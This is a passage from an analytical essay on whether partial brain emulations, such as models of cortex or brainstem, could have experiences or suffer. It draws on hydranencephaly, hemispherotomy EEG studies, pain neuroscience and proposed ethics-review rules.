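One reply is that many of the children have some cortex left. How much this matters depends on whether the remaining tissue works, which a structural scan can't show. The reply is also much weaker against the animal experiments, because the experimenters chose what to remove.

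A more serious reply is that behaviour can occur without experience. In blindsight, people with damage to visual cortex respond to things they insist they can't see. The philosopher Matthias Michel told Scientific American that unconscious processes drive most of our behaviour, and this could be true of everything the children do. Solms answers that blindsight concerns vision, whereas the children seem to express feelings. But some people with brain damage laugh or cry without feeling amused or sad, so expressions of emotion can also mislead. Solms's better argument is that we accept similar behaviour as evidence that dogs and cats have feelings. Michel accepts that dogs and cats are conscious, but partly because they have a cortex, and the dispute is about whether consciousness requires one.

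*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* defends the consensus that humans need a cortex for experience and calls some of the arguments for subcortical feelings "overreaching". *Towards a comparative science of emotion* also describes the brainstem hypothesis as a minority view, but concludes that the evidence doesn't rule it out.

People who attribute consciousness to the brainstem also point out that a small injury there can cause a coma. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* describes a comparison of brainstem injuries that caused comas with ones that did not. Those that caused comas were significantly more likely to include one small area of the pons, the middle part of the brainstem. Surgeons can remove a much larger area of cortex without making a patient unconscious.

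Nearly everyone who favours the cortex accepts these facts. They regard the brainstem as an enabling condition, meaning that experience requires it but occurs elsewhere. Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, compares it to a computer's power cable, which the computer needs to run a program but which doesn't run the program itself. Even a small cut in the cable can stop everything. Both sides therefore predict that brainstem damage will cause a coma, so we can't use the lesions to decide between them.

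The contrast between brainstem and cortex is also less sharp than it seems. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* explains that researchers increasingly attribute comas to combined injuries across an arousal network, not to damage in a single nucleus. Some cortical injuries also cause loss of consciousness. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* (Snider, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) found that these injuries tend to lie in areas whose activity falls when activity in part of the brainstem rises, and vice versa. Merker himself says that massive damage to both sides of the cortex typically leaves an adult in a vegetative state. He attributes this to the damage it does to brainstem mechanisms that normally receive signals from the cortex.

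The children's brains developed without a working cortex, but modellers emulating a brainstem would probably copy one from a normal adult animal. Without its cortical inputs, the copy would be more like the brainstem of an injured adult. Even if Merker is right about the children, the copy might not be conscious unless the modellers replaced those inputs or let it adapt to their absence.

The children's behaviour is the best evidence for the brainstem view, but it justifies little more than taking the view seriously. Anil Seth, who leans towards the cortex, told Scientific American that there isn't enough evidence to support either side fully. Focused ultrasound, which can stimulate deep structures through the skull, may help settle the question. Michel says he would be "blown away" if it restored the sensation of pain to someone who had lost it through cortical damage.

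### What each theory permits

The table applies each theory to faithful emulations of four parts of a mammal's brain. "Candidate" means the theory gives a serious reason to think the model might be a subject of experience. The entries assume that modellers supply whatever background input a region needs to stay active. All entries except those in the two rows for integrated information theory also assume that the right program can be enough for experience.

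| Theory | Visual cortex alone | Whole cortex | Brainstem alone | Cortex with thalamus and brainstem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Candidate | Candidate | No | Candidate |
| Global workspace | No | Candidate | No | Candidate |
| Higher-order | No | Candidate | No | Candidate |
| Integrated information, on an ordinary computer | No | No | No | No |
| Integrated information, on brain-like hardware | Candidate | Candidate | Candidate | Candidate |
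| Upper brainstem (Merker, Panksepp and Solms, Devor) | No | No | Candidate | Candidate |
| Brainstem and cortex together (Penfield and Jasper) | No | No | No | Candidate |

Some of these one-word entries are less certain than they appear. Merker's system extends from the midbrain into the region around the hypothalamus, so a model that stopped at the top of the brainstem would lack part of it. Some higher-order theorists, such as Edmund Rolls, stress mechanisms that may exist only in primates. On that view, neither a mouse nor an emulation of one would be a candidate for sentience.

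A rule that allowed only models of cortex would be safe if the upper-brainstem theories are right, but unsafe on most of the cortical theories, because it would permit models of the whole cortex, including the prefrontal areas that Dehaene and Lau think are involved in consciousness. A rule that allowed only brainstem models would have the opposite problem. Birch notices a similar reversal with brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. People who favour the brainstem tend to be more cautious in debates about fish and insects, but people who favour the cortex have more reason to worry about organoids made only of cortical tissue.

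Leaving the brainstem out of a cortex model may not make it safe. Defenders of a cortex-only rule might argue that it does on every theory, since nearly everyone agrees that human experience requires a working brainstem. But that agreement concerns living brains, and in a model, software can do the brainstem's job of keeping the cortex active. Living cortex without its usual inputs falls into slow, sleep-like rhythms, so modellers who want realistic waking activity have to supply a substitute for those inputs. On the cortical theories, the substitute could remove the obstacle that was supposed to make the model safe. The Fugaku simulation's lack of detailed sensory input is a good reason to doubt that it has a working global workspace, but its makers would presumably like to overcome this limitation.

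The cerebellum is probably the easiest large region to permit in a brain model, despite its huge number of neurons, because people born without one show that experience doesn't depend on it. Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, objects that researchers have discounted substantial evidence linking the cerebellum to consciousness, but a region can influence experience without being able to produce it alone.

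### Birch's brainstem rule

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, has proposed a brainstem rule for organoids that people with different theories of sentience could accept. He calls something a sentience candidate if the evidence suggests a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if we know enough to identify the risks to its welfare and design precautions. Under the rule, an organoid is a sentience candidate if it develops or connects to a working brainstem, including the midbrain, that "regulates arousal and leads to sleep-wake cycles". An artificial equivalent also counts.

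Under Birch's rule, an organoid that meets the condition is a candidate for sentience, but it may not be sentient. Failing the condition doesn't rule out candidature, because Birch says explicitly that there may be other routes to it, based on other theories. An advocate of partial emulation therefore can't cite the rule as permission for any model that lacks a brainstem.

Birch thinks current organoids are not sentience candidates, partly because they lack a brainstem, active blood flow and sleep-wake cycles. He adds that scientists have worked with small samples of cortical tissue for years without anyone suggesting the samples might be sentient. Size is not one of his reasons. A bee, with around a million neurons, is a sentience candidate, and some organoids are already about as large. Researchers hope to make them ten times larger.

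The rule would need changes to cover computer models. Without the word "organoid", it could apply to a laptop, which has a sleep mode and a system for regulating its own activity. A version for software should cover only models that reproduce the workings of nervous tissue.

Sleep is another difficulty. A living brainstem produces both waking and sleep, so a sleep-wake cycle is useful evidence that the brainstem works. But a programmer can keep an emulated brainstem permanently awake. The rule would then not cover the model, even though it might have more experience than one that slept. A better question for software is whether anything puts the model into a waking state, regardless of what supplies the input or whether the model ever sleeps.

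Birch would treat a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse as a sentience candidate if it showed the behaviour that makes the real animal a candidate. This test can be applied to a virtual mouse that tends its wounds, but not to an emulated patch of cortex, which has no body and no behaviour to compare with an animal's. Neither this test nor Birch's rule for organoids therefore covers region-level models. His book partly fills the gap by also treating a system as a candidate if it has, by design or by accident, acquired a feature such as a global workspace. That could cover an emulation of the whole cortex but probably not one of visual cortex alone.

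Birch's rule and test also concern only sentience, whereas premise 1 is that a region-level model has no experiences of any kind. If an emulated visual cortex saw colours but felt nothing about them, premise 1 would be false, but the model would not be a sentience candidate.

### Choosing a rule when experts disagree

The most cautious approach is to regulate any emulation that is a candidate for consciousness under at least one credible theory. Browning and Veit (2023) defend a similar approach for organoids. They would regulate research on any organoid whose neural architecture is sufficient for consciousness under some credible theory. Every column in the table contains at least one "Candidate", so this approach would bring all four emulations under regulation, even without the row for brain-like hardware.

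What regulators can permit depends heavily on which theories they count as credible. In its full form, integrated information theory implies that any causally integrated system, including an organoid made of kidney tissue, has some form of consciousness. If regulators prohibited work on everything the theory counts as conscious, they could hardly permit anything. But if they can exclude a theory because its implications are inconvenient, the approach is no longer very cautious.

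Averaging avoids giving any theory a veto. Regulators would estimate how likely each theory is to be true and how likely a model is to be a subject if it is, then add up the results:

P(subject) = Σ P(theory) × P(subject, if the theory is true)

Suppose someone who favours the cortex assigns a probability of 15% to recurrent processing, 25% to the global workspace and 20% to higher-order theories. They assign 15% to the upper-brainstem theories, 5% to Penfield and Jasper's view and 20% to views on which no program is enough for sentience. Someone who favours the brainstem assigns 5% to each of the three cortical theories and 60% to the upper-brainstem theories, and agrees on the rest. Both think a model marked "Candidate" under a theory has a 50% chance of being a subject if that theory is true. These numbers are invented, but they produce a useful pattern.

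| Chance of being a subject | Visual cortex alone | Whole cortex | Brainstem alone | Cortex with thalamus and brainstem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the cortex | 7.5% | 30% | 7.5% | 40% |
| Favours the brainstem | 2.5% | 7.5% | 30% | 40% |

The two agree completely about the combined model and roughly about visual cortex, but differ by a factor of four on each of the others. A committee could safely rank the combined model as the most worrying and visual cortex as one of the least. But it would have to settle the argument about theories before it could use the method to decide whether a whole cortex is safer than a brainstem. Birch warns that nobody can put precise, agreed probabilities on sentience in an organoid and expects review boards to weigh the risk only in broad terms, and the same surely applies to emulations.

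Birch proposes agreeing on a list of five positions that deserve serious attention, without ranking them by probability. The most restrictive limits sentience to primates, and the next limits it to mammals, which have a distinctive cortex. The third also includes animals whose brains have other structures that do the same job as that cortex, such as birds. The last two hold that a midbrain is enough, one only in vertebrates and the other also in animals with equivalent structures, such as insects. Birch leaves out the full version of integrated information theory as too speculative, along with any theory based on the cerebellum.

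What belongs on this list is also disputed. Replies to Birch's *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) include Daniel West's "Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus". A supporter of integrated information theory could reasonably object that Birch's list excludes the theory before the debate has begun. Still, the list is easier to use than an average, because people can agree that a position is worth considering even if they disagree greatly about how likely it is. It is also less drastic than a veto, because a candidate is owed precautions proportionate to the risk, which needn't mean a ban.

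A list of this kind supports a narrower version of premise 1 for partial emulation. Today's digital twin and a faithful emulation of the cerebellum would need no special precautions. Emulations of the whole cortex or the upper brainstem would need ethical review, even though each is only part of a brain. An emulation of visual cortex is a borderline case that depends mainly on how seriously regulators take Lamme's theory. Its makers could reduce the concern by leaving out feedback between visual areas, but this would probably make the emulation less accurate, since adding such feedback improved the Allen Institute's model of V1.

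## What surgically isolated cortex shows

In some children with severe epilepsy, surgeons perform a hemispherotomy to stop seizures from spreading. They cut the nerve connections between one half of the cortex and the rest of the brain but leave the tissue in place with its blood supply. The disconnected half is the closest living counterpart to an emulation of an isolated region, so its activity is some of the best evidence available for or against premise 1, that such an emulation would not be a subject of experience.

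### Islands of awareness

An island of awareness is a stream of experience that isn't shaped by sensory input and can't be expressed through movement. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) approaches the idea through people who are partly cut off from the world. Dreamers receive little from their senses and can hardly move. The anaesthetic ketamine can block signals from the body and the outside world while the patient has vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. In the worst cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain, patients lose all movement and much of their sensation, and some later recall having been vividly conscious. These cases weaken the argument that a brain model can't have experiences because it has no body. But all these people have whole brains and can report their experiences afterwards, which an island could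 never do.

Bayne and colleagues consider three possible islands. One is a brain kept alive outside the body. In 2019, researchers connected pig brains to an artificial circulation system up to four hours after death and restored many cellular functions for several hours. They saw activity at synapses but no organised activity across the brain, perhaps because the fluid they pumped through it contained a drug that suppresses neural firing. Nobody knows what would happen without the drug. The other two possible islands are brain organoids and the disconnected hemisphere.

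The pig brain is closer to a whole brain emulation, and an organoid has never had contact with the world. A disconnected hemisphere is cortex that developed in a living child and was then cut off from the thalamus and brainstem. An emulation of cortex copied from an adult animal would have wiring shaped by a similar history.

Some philosophers think experience partly consists of interaction with the body and the environment. If they are right, islands of awareness are impossible, and no region-level model that merely responds to stimuli can have experiences. Bayne and colleagues point out that most theories of consciousness place its basis entirely inside the brain and so allow islands, though the theories differ on which brain tissue could support one.

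### Ten children before and after surgery

*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) studied ten children treated at a hospital in Milan. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and only the rear part of one hemisphere, which includes visual cortex, in the other three. The researchers went back to routine recordings of brain waves (EEG), made with 19 scalp electrodes while the children were awake. Each child had one recording from the year before surgery and another from 7 to 35 months after it. A neurologist removed the stretches with epileptic activity, leaving about 4 to 13 minutes per recording.

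The researchers measured the strength of slow waves, those that repeat between once every two seconds and twice a second. They also calculated the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the power of the signal falls as frequency rises:

P(f) ∝ f^β

Here P is power, f is frequency and β is the exponent. The signal has 100 times as much power at 1 Hz as at 10 Hz if β is −2, and 1,000 times as much if β is −3. A more negative exponent therefore means slow activity makes up more of the signal's power. The measure is useful here because it doesn't depend on whether a person can respond. Earlier studies found that it distinguishes unconscious patients from people who are conscious but unresponsive, including those who dream under ketamine.

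After surgery, the exponent became more negative and slow waves grew stronger in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. Colombo and colleagues compared the exponents with those of 44 healthy children who had fallen asleep during a daytime recording. Before surgery, the diseased cortex had values between those of wakefulness and the lightest stage of sleep. Afterwards, its values were between those of the two deepest stages of non-REM sleep, while each child's connected hemisphere stayed in the waking range. The three children with partial disconnections showed much the same pattern as the other seven.

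The connected hemisphere had also lost its links to the other side, but it kept its connections to the thalamus and brainstem, and its activity did not slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore conclude that the slowing in the disconnected hemisphere comes mainly from the loss of input from below the cortex. With only ten children, the study could have missed a small change, and slow waves did strengthen a little in nine of the ten connected hemispheres. But the much larger change on the disconnected side supports their interpretation.

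The isolated cortex's activity differed from normal sleep. It had no spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus produces during sleep, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than a sleeping child's. Anil Seth, who worked on the study, said in Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* that "you can't really say it's 'sleep'", because real sleep is carefully orchestrated. His colleague Marcello Massimini calls the pattern a "default state" of disconnected cortex.

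Experiments on animals fit this description. When researchers cut beneath a piece of cortex measuring 10 by 6 millimetres, it was active only about once every 10 to 30 seconds. A piece measuring 30 by 20 millimetres produced a steady rhythm of about one wave a second. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that the MICrONS project mapped is far smaller than either, so it would probably be silent most of the time if it were alive and isolated.

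Slow waves are evidence against experience because they interrupt the complex exchange of signals that many researchers think consciousness requires. Recordings from inside the brain show that cortical neurons repeatedly fall silent together during these waves. But people sometimes dream in deep sleep. Colombo and colleagues cite a survey in which about 30% of reports from the deepest stage described some experience. Some people with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, are awake and conscious despite very strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes could also miss a small patch of cortex that remains active.

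The size and steepness of the children's slow waves make dreaming less likely than the 30% figure suggests. Sleepers are more likely to report an experience after large, steep waves, which are thought to be triggered by signals from the brainstem and thalamus. The waves in the isolated cortex look more like the small, shallow kind, after which sleepers tend to report no experience, though confirming this would require recordings with more electrodes. Colombo and colleagues' conclusion of "absent or reduced awareness" seems about right.

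### Networks that outlast consciousness

The default-mode network is a set of cortical areas whose activity rises together when people daydream, remember or think about themselves. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues found organised networks in brain scans of two children's isolated hemispheres, but took the overall pattern as a sign of reduced consciousness (*Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, 2020).

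Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after the operation and 24 healthy volunteers. Only eight of the isolated hemispheres had little enough damage in the relevant areas to analyse. In those eight, activity at the back of the default-mode network still rose and fell with activity at the front, as it did in the volunteers. In healthy people, activity in some other areas falls when activity in the network rises, but this opposition was much weaker in the isolated hemispheres. Anaesthesia and disorders of consciousness weaken it too, so Bauer and colleagues suggest that any consciousness in the isolated hemisphere may be reduced. They also warn that some signal may have leaked across the midline from the healthy side.

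They describe default-mode activity as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. There is good evidence that it isn't sufficient. *Isoflurane-Induced Burst Suppression Increases Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Monkey Brain* reports the default-mode network in monkeys anaesthetised so deeply that their brain waves alternated between bursts and near silence. Whether it is necessary is less clear because, as Colombo and colleagues point out, psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while people have vivid experiences.

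The network probably survives because its areas are physically connected. *Sleep Neuroimaging and Models of Consciousness* gives this explanation for its persistence in deep sleep, and recommends allowing for the strength of the anatomical connections before interpreting the scans. Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, compared scans with a map of the nerve fibres between regions. Activity followed the map more closely under the anaesthetic propofol and in non-REM sleep than in wakefulness. A hemispherotomy leaves many of the fibres within the isolated hemisphere in place, so the network would probably survive whether or not the tissue was conscious.

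The scans and the EEG also measure different things. Bauer and colleagues analysed changes in blood oxygen that take roughly 12 to 110 seconds to rise and fall, whereas a slow wave lasts about a second. Blood oxygen in two areas can rise and fall together over a minute while their neurons stop firing every second. The findings are therefore compatible, and the EEG is the better guide to whether the isolated cortex is conscious.

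### Waking activity without a brainstem

A faithful emulation of cortex, with nothing in place of the thalamus and brainstem, should fall into slow waves as the children's cortex did. An advocate of partial emulation could reasonably cite the surgical evidence in support of premise 1 for such a model. But most modellers want an awake cortex, and they can get one without adding a brainstem. The surgical studies do not address computer models, so this argument is an untested inference from how the models are built.

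The digital twin of mouse visual cortex was trained on recordings from awake mice, so its training data include the effects of the brainstem keeping each mouse's cortex awake. The twin also uses pupil size and running speed to adjust for arousal, but it is nearly as accurate without that adjustment, so its waking-like responses presumably depend mostly on its other weights. It reproduces waking responses without a brainstem, and it has no sleep-like state because it was never trained on recordings from a sleeping mouse.

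Builders of biophysical models set the state by hand. The model that Sacha and colleagues built covers 68 regions of human cortex, and each region's equations describe the average behaviour of a network of spiking neurons. Whenever an excitatory neuron fires, an adaptation current that makes it harder to fire again increases by an amount b. The current then decays over a time τ of half a second. If the neuron fires steadily at a rate ν, the current settles at an average of

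W = b × ν × τ

In the model's waking state, the adaptation parameter b is 5 picoamps, so a neuron firing ten times a second would have an adaptation current of 25 picoamps. In non-REM sleep b is 120 picoamps, which would make the current 600 picoamps at the same rate. The network can't keep firing against a current that strong, so it falls silent until the current decays, then starts again. This cycle produces slow waves. Changing b replaces the action of acetylcholine, the chemical that keeps adaptation weak in a living brain during wakefulness. The model also receives a constant background drive and random noise, which stand in for input from neurons outside it.

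If slow waves in isolated cortex result from a missing input that modellers can replace with a few numbers, then the children's EEG is no evidence that a model running in its waking state is unconscious. Bayne and colleagues similarly suggest that stimulating living isolated cortex directly might make it excitable enough again to restore "some form of consciousness".

The best objection is that a model can reproduce the statistics of waking activity without reproducing its causes. A recording of someone's waking brain waves has the right statistics, but nobody thinks the recording is awake. The objection holds for the twin because its predicted neural activities have no effect on one another, so its waking responses are no reason to think it has experiences. This would still be true if researchers added the brainstem's neurons to its outputs, so the lack of a brainstem is not the reason.

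The objection is weaker against a detailed biophysical model. Slow waves matter because they interrupt the exchange of signals between neurons. When a modeller lowers b, the simulated neurons really resume that exchange, and each neuron's activity again helps cause activity in others. The model lacks only the system that would normally keep them excitable.

Whether a program can replace the activity below the cortex depends on what that activity contributes. The brainstem may only trigger experience, which Bayne and colleagues compare to lightning starting a forest fire that a cigarette could also have started. In that case, a number in a program may do just as well. But if activity below the cortex is itself part of the physical basis of experience, no setting in a cortex model can replace it. Bayne and colleagues add that the answer may vary between structures. The brainstem's arousal systems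 might be replaceable while parts of the thalamus that bind distant cortical areas together are not. A cortex model with hand-set excitability would then be awake in one sense but would not be a subject of experience.

The perturbational complexity index measures how complex a patient's EEG is after a magnetic pulse to the cortex. It detects consciousness well even in patients who can't respond, and Bauer and colleagues recommend trying it on isolated hemispheres. Sacha and colleagues ran a simulated version of the test on their model, which scored higher with waking settings than with settings for sleep or anaesthesia. But the model reduces each region to a few equations for average activity, and hardly anyone would call it conscious. Researchers validated the test on human brains, so a high score is much weaker evidence of consciousness in a system this different. *Islands of Awareness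 or Cortical Complexity?*, a letter from the University of Liège's GIGA-Consciousness research unit, questions the use of such measures even for isolated living cortex.

An ethics board could still ask which state an emulation of cortex will run in. Slow waves throughout would be some evidence against experience, as they are in the children's isolated cortex. A laboratory studying how slow waves spread could accept a rule limiting its emulation to them, but one studying vision could not.

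## Leaving out the circuits for pain and emotion

A model of awake cortex might have experiences, so advocates of partial emulation may have to fall back on premise 2, that even a model with experiences won't suffer if its makers leave out the circuits for pain and emotion. To leave them out, modellers need to know which circuits those are. Scientists have traced pain through the brain more thoroughly than any other kind of suffering, but they still disagree about where in the brain it is felt.

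### From the skin to the cortex

When a mouse steps on something hot, sensory neurons called nociceptors respond to the threat of tissue damage and signal to the spinal cord. Local neurons there strengthen or weaken the signal before it goes on to the brain. The signal then travels along several routes at once, according to *Pain Perception and Modulation* (van Strien and Hollmann, 2025).

One route leads to the parabrachial complex, a group of neurons in the pons that responds to many kinds of threat. It sends signals to the amygdala, which helps give events their emotional significance, and can also trigger escape without input from higher brain areas. The periaqueductal grey, in the midbrain, coordinates defensive behaviour. It also sends signals down towards the spinal cord that strengthen or weaken incoming pain signals, and opioid painkillers work largely by acting on this pathway.

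Other signals go through the thalamus to the cortex. The somatosensory areas, which process touch, help determine where the injury is and how intense the pain is. So does the back of the insula, a region of cortex folded deep in the side of the brain. The front of the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, a strip near the midline, have more to do with how unpleasant the pain is. Van Strien and Hollmann warn that this division is too neat and that no region deals only with pain.

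Detecting damage, or nociception, is also different from feeling pain. A reflex can correct someone's posture before they notice any discomfort, and people can feel severe pain in a limb they no longer have. Leaving nociceptors out of a model therefore doesn't guarantee that it can't feel pain.

### Feeling pain without minding it

The most promising evidence for premise 2 comes from people with pain asymbolia, a very rare condition in which they feel pain but aren't bothered by it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases since Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first in 1928. Their patient could tell sharp from dull but didn't find painful stimuli unpleasant. She hardly reacted to being pricked or struck, and they wrote that she "never attempts to avoid the investigator" (quoted in Gerrans, 2024, *Pain suffering and the self*).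 If brain damage can remove the unpleasantness and leave the sensation, a modeller might do the same by deleting the right region.

Surgeons have tried something similar. In a cingulotomy, they destroy part of the anterior cingulate cortex or the fibres beside it to treat pain that nothing else relieves. *Pavlovian fear memory induced by activation in the anterior cingulate cortex* cites early reports that removing this cortex made pain much less unpleasant, although patients could still judge its strength and location. In a study from 2001, however, most patients reported only mild improvement after a year and still had significant pain. *The cingulum* reports a suggestion that patients are more easily distracted from their pain after the operation, which would be different from losing the capacity to suffer.

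Gerrans also doubts that the brain has a separate module for unpleasantness. Researchers usually link distress to the front of the insula, yet asymbolia tends to follow damage further back. People who had lobotomies for chronic pain said that the pain felt the same but no longer troubled them, yet their automatic reactions to painful stimuli were normal or even exaggerated. Flinching is therefore poor evidence that a person or a virtual mouse is suffering.

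A man known as Roger is the hardest case for any plan to prevent pain by leaving out a short list of brain regions. When he was 28, a viral infection destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala, on both sides of the brain. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, tested him at 55 by putting his hand in water at 0°C on four separate days. He pulled it out after an average of 87 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. He gave the pain the highest possible rating in three of the four trials, and shouted "I want it out!" during one of them. Warm water caused him no pain, although a curtain hid the tank and nobody told him whether to expect warm or cold water.

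Roger's ratings, heart rate, sweating and facial expressions all indicated real pain, although his outbursts may partly reflect poor self-control. He seemed to suffer more than the healthy men, who were much younger on average, even though his brain lacked most of the regions a modeller would think of deleting first.

### Where pain is felt

Marshall Devor, one of the scientists who attribute consciousness to the brainstem, uses pain as his main example. In *Pain, cortex, and consciousness*, Devor (2007) argued that neither stimulating the cortex nor epileptic seizures spreading across it cause pain, and that damage to the cortex doesn't abolish pain. In *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem*, Baron and Devor (2022) repeated the argument a little more cautiously, calling it virtually impossible to evoke pain by stimulating the cortex.

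Baron, Minert and Devor (2025) also give an evolutionary explanation in *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience*. Recognising a predator by sight takes a great deal of computation, which the cortex provides. The message of pain is simply to fight or flee, and they argue that it is already available at the first synapse in the spinal cord. They propose that consciousness began with pain, long before the cortex evolved.

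The claim about stimulation is too strong. Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, stimulated the insula of 50 people who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. The researchers accepted a report only if the person gave it again on repeated stimulation, gave a stronger one at a higher current, and gave none during sham stimulation. Of 342 sites, 56 produced pain, heat or both, mostly towards the back of the insula. Another 11 produced anxiety or nervousness, all towards the front. *The Role of the Insular Cortex in Pain* adds that the only other cortical area known to produce pain when stimulated is the neighbouring secondary somatosensory cortex.

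Painful seizures are rare, affecting between 0.2% and 2.8% of people with epilepsy according to *Paroxysmal pain as the only presentation of focal epilepsy* (Garcez, Marques and colleagues, 2020). When a seizure does cause pain in a limb, it tends to start in or next to the insula. If only a small, deep patch of cortex can produce pain, most seizures will miss it, so the rarity of painful seizures is weak evidence that the brainstem produces pain.

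None of this shows that pain is felt in the insula. These people had intact brains, and current applied to the insula can affect the thalamus and brainstem through the insula's connections. Roger's case suggests that the insula isn't necessary, but he still had his thalamus, his brainstem and most of his somatosensory cortex, and Feinstein and colleagues couldn't tell which of these he relied on. They tried scanning him during pain, but he moved too much.

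Children born without most of their cortex are the closest thing to a test of the brainstem alone. *The fetal pain paradox* cites a survey in which 96% of their parents said their child could feel pain. Like the other evidence about these children, the parents' reports rest on behaviour, and the lobotomy patients show that behaviour can be a very poor guide to suffering.

### What the exclusion list would contain

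The table shows what modellers would have to leave out on four views of where the unpleasantness of pain arises.

| Where it arises | What to leave out | What could stay |
|---|---|---|
| Insula and cingulate cortex | The whole insula, the front and middle of the cingulate, the secondary somatosensory cortex and, to be safe, the amygdala | Visual cortex, thalamus, brainstem |
| Brainstem (Baron and Devor) | The parabrachial complex, the periaqueductal grey and the rest of the upper brainstem | The whole cortex |
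| Regions that survived in Roger (Feinstein and colleagues) | The brainstem, the thalamus, the somatosensory cortex and cortex bordering the cingulate | The insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala |
| Activity spread across many regions (van Strien and Hollmann) | Everything above, with no guarantee that this is enough | Perhaps visual cortex |

The Fugaku simulation of the whole mouse cortex, for example, would count as leaving out the circuits for pain on Baron and Devor's view, but not on the first view, because it includes the insula and cingulate.

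Suffering also takes forms other than pain, such as fear, thirst, breathlessness and despair. To exclude these, modellers would also have to leave out at least the hypothalamus, the brain's reward circuit and the lateral habenula, a small structure beside the thalamus that responds to punishment, disappointment and rewards that fail to arrive. Parvizi and colleagues found that the sites that caused anxiety were separate from those that caused pain, even in people whose pain was clearly unpleasant. Deleting only the anxiety sites might therefore leave pain intact.

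Combining all these lists would be the cautious choice. Models of visual cortex and the cerebellum would still be allowed, but those regions were among the easiest to permit anyway. Premise 2 would be more useful if it could show that a larger model is safe, such as one of the whole cortex without the insula and cingulate. But that model would be safe only according to the first view in the table and the brainstem view.

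### Why deleting a region may not be enough

Even an agreed list of circuits to leave out might not work, partly because emotional signals reach regions that would not be on it. The locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus involved in arousal, sends fibres throughout the cortex, and emotions affect activity in somatosensory cortex. Visual cortex also carries information about reward. In 2006, Marshall Shuler and Mark Bear reported that once rats had learned to expect water some time after a flash of light, many neurons in their primary visual cortex signalled when the water was due.

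A model trained on recordings from such animals would pick up some of this information. But having information about a reward isn't the same as feeling pleasure, since a spreadsheet of feeding times also has information about when a rat will be pleased. In the digital twin of mouse visual cortex, signs of arousal only adjust the predicted responses to a video, and nothing in the model is better or worse off as a result. The concern is greater for an emulation that uses these signals as an animal does, to decide what to seek and avoid.

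Removing pain circuits might also make a model's condition worse, because many of them suppress pain. Suppose the strength of a pain signal is excitation minus inhibition, and a model has 10 units of excitation and 7 of inhibition, so its signal is 3. If a modeller deletes a region that supplies 4 units of the excitation and all of the inhibition, the signal rises to 6, because the remaining excitation is no longer inhibited.

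Something like this may have happened to Roger. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that his missing regions normally help to control pain, not to produce it. They also note that only two studies had carefully measured responses to painful heat or cold after a cingulotomy, and in both the patient found the stimuli more intense and unpleasant than before the surgery. Strokes in the thalamus often cause lasting pain. *Thalamic disinhibition hypothesis* (Craig, 1998) describes how patients feel this kind of pain in a part of the body that has become less sensitive to pinpricks and heat. A modeller who tested only how a damaged model responds to injury could therefore miss that it was in constant pain and conclude that it felt less pain than before.

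Deleting part of the brainstem carries a similar risk. Baron and Devor (2023), in *From molecule to oblivion*, describe a tiny area of the rat brainstem where an injection of anaesthetic makes the whole animal unconscious, even though it reaches no more than about 1,900 neurons. When the researchers destroyed this area, the rats didn't fall into a coma. They slept less and needed nearly lethal doses of some anaesthetics to lose consciousness. Baron and Devor say the area is not a "center of consciousness". It works more like an off switch, so leaving it out of a model to prevent consciousness might instead make the model harder to put to sleep.

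Leaving out a circuit also differs from leaving out what the circuit does. Suppose a team removes the amygdala from a model of a mouse brain, then trains the remaining network to reproduce both the neural activity and the behaviour of real mice:

total error = error in activity + λ × error in behaviour

Here λ sets how heavily behaviour counts in training. If it is zero and the recordings come only from visual cortex, training does little to make the network represent danger. If it is large, and the real mice avoided a chamber where they had received shocks, the network can reduce its error by learning to treat that chamber as bad. Some other part of the model would then do work that the amygdala does in a mouse, although the model would still be listed anatomically as having no amygdala.

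Brains may also compensate for missing regions. Roger had 27 years to recover between his illness and the tests, and Feinstein and colleagues suspect that his brain rewired itself to preserve his capacity for pain because pain is so important for survival. A biophysical model can't rewire itself in this way if its connections stay fixed after the deletion. For a model that learns, an ethics board would need to know what it was trained to do as well as which regions it contains.

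### Painkillers in software

Under Anders Sandberg's rule, researchers should treat an emulated mouse with its pain circuits switched off like a real mouse whose pain circuits have been blocked. Researchers need not give such a mouse as much pain relief as an ordinary one, but the rules on animal research still apply to it.

In the 2014 paper that sets out this rule, Sandberg also proposes software counterparts of painkillers. Researchers could change an emulation's settings to imitate a drug, or block the output of its pain system, which would in theory give perfect relief without side effects. He also suggests leaving out the pain pathways, or running an emulation too briefly for it to experience anything. These measures would be easy to reverse and more precise than anything possible in a living animal. But Sandberg warns that they depend on understanding pain, because an undiscovered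 system of suffering could go on causing distress. This is a serious limitation because where pain is felt is still disputed.

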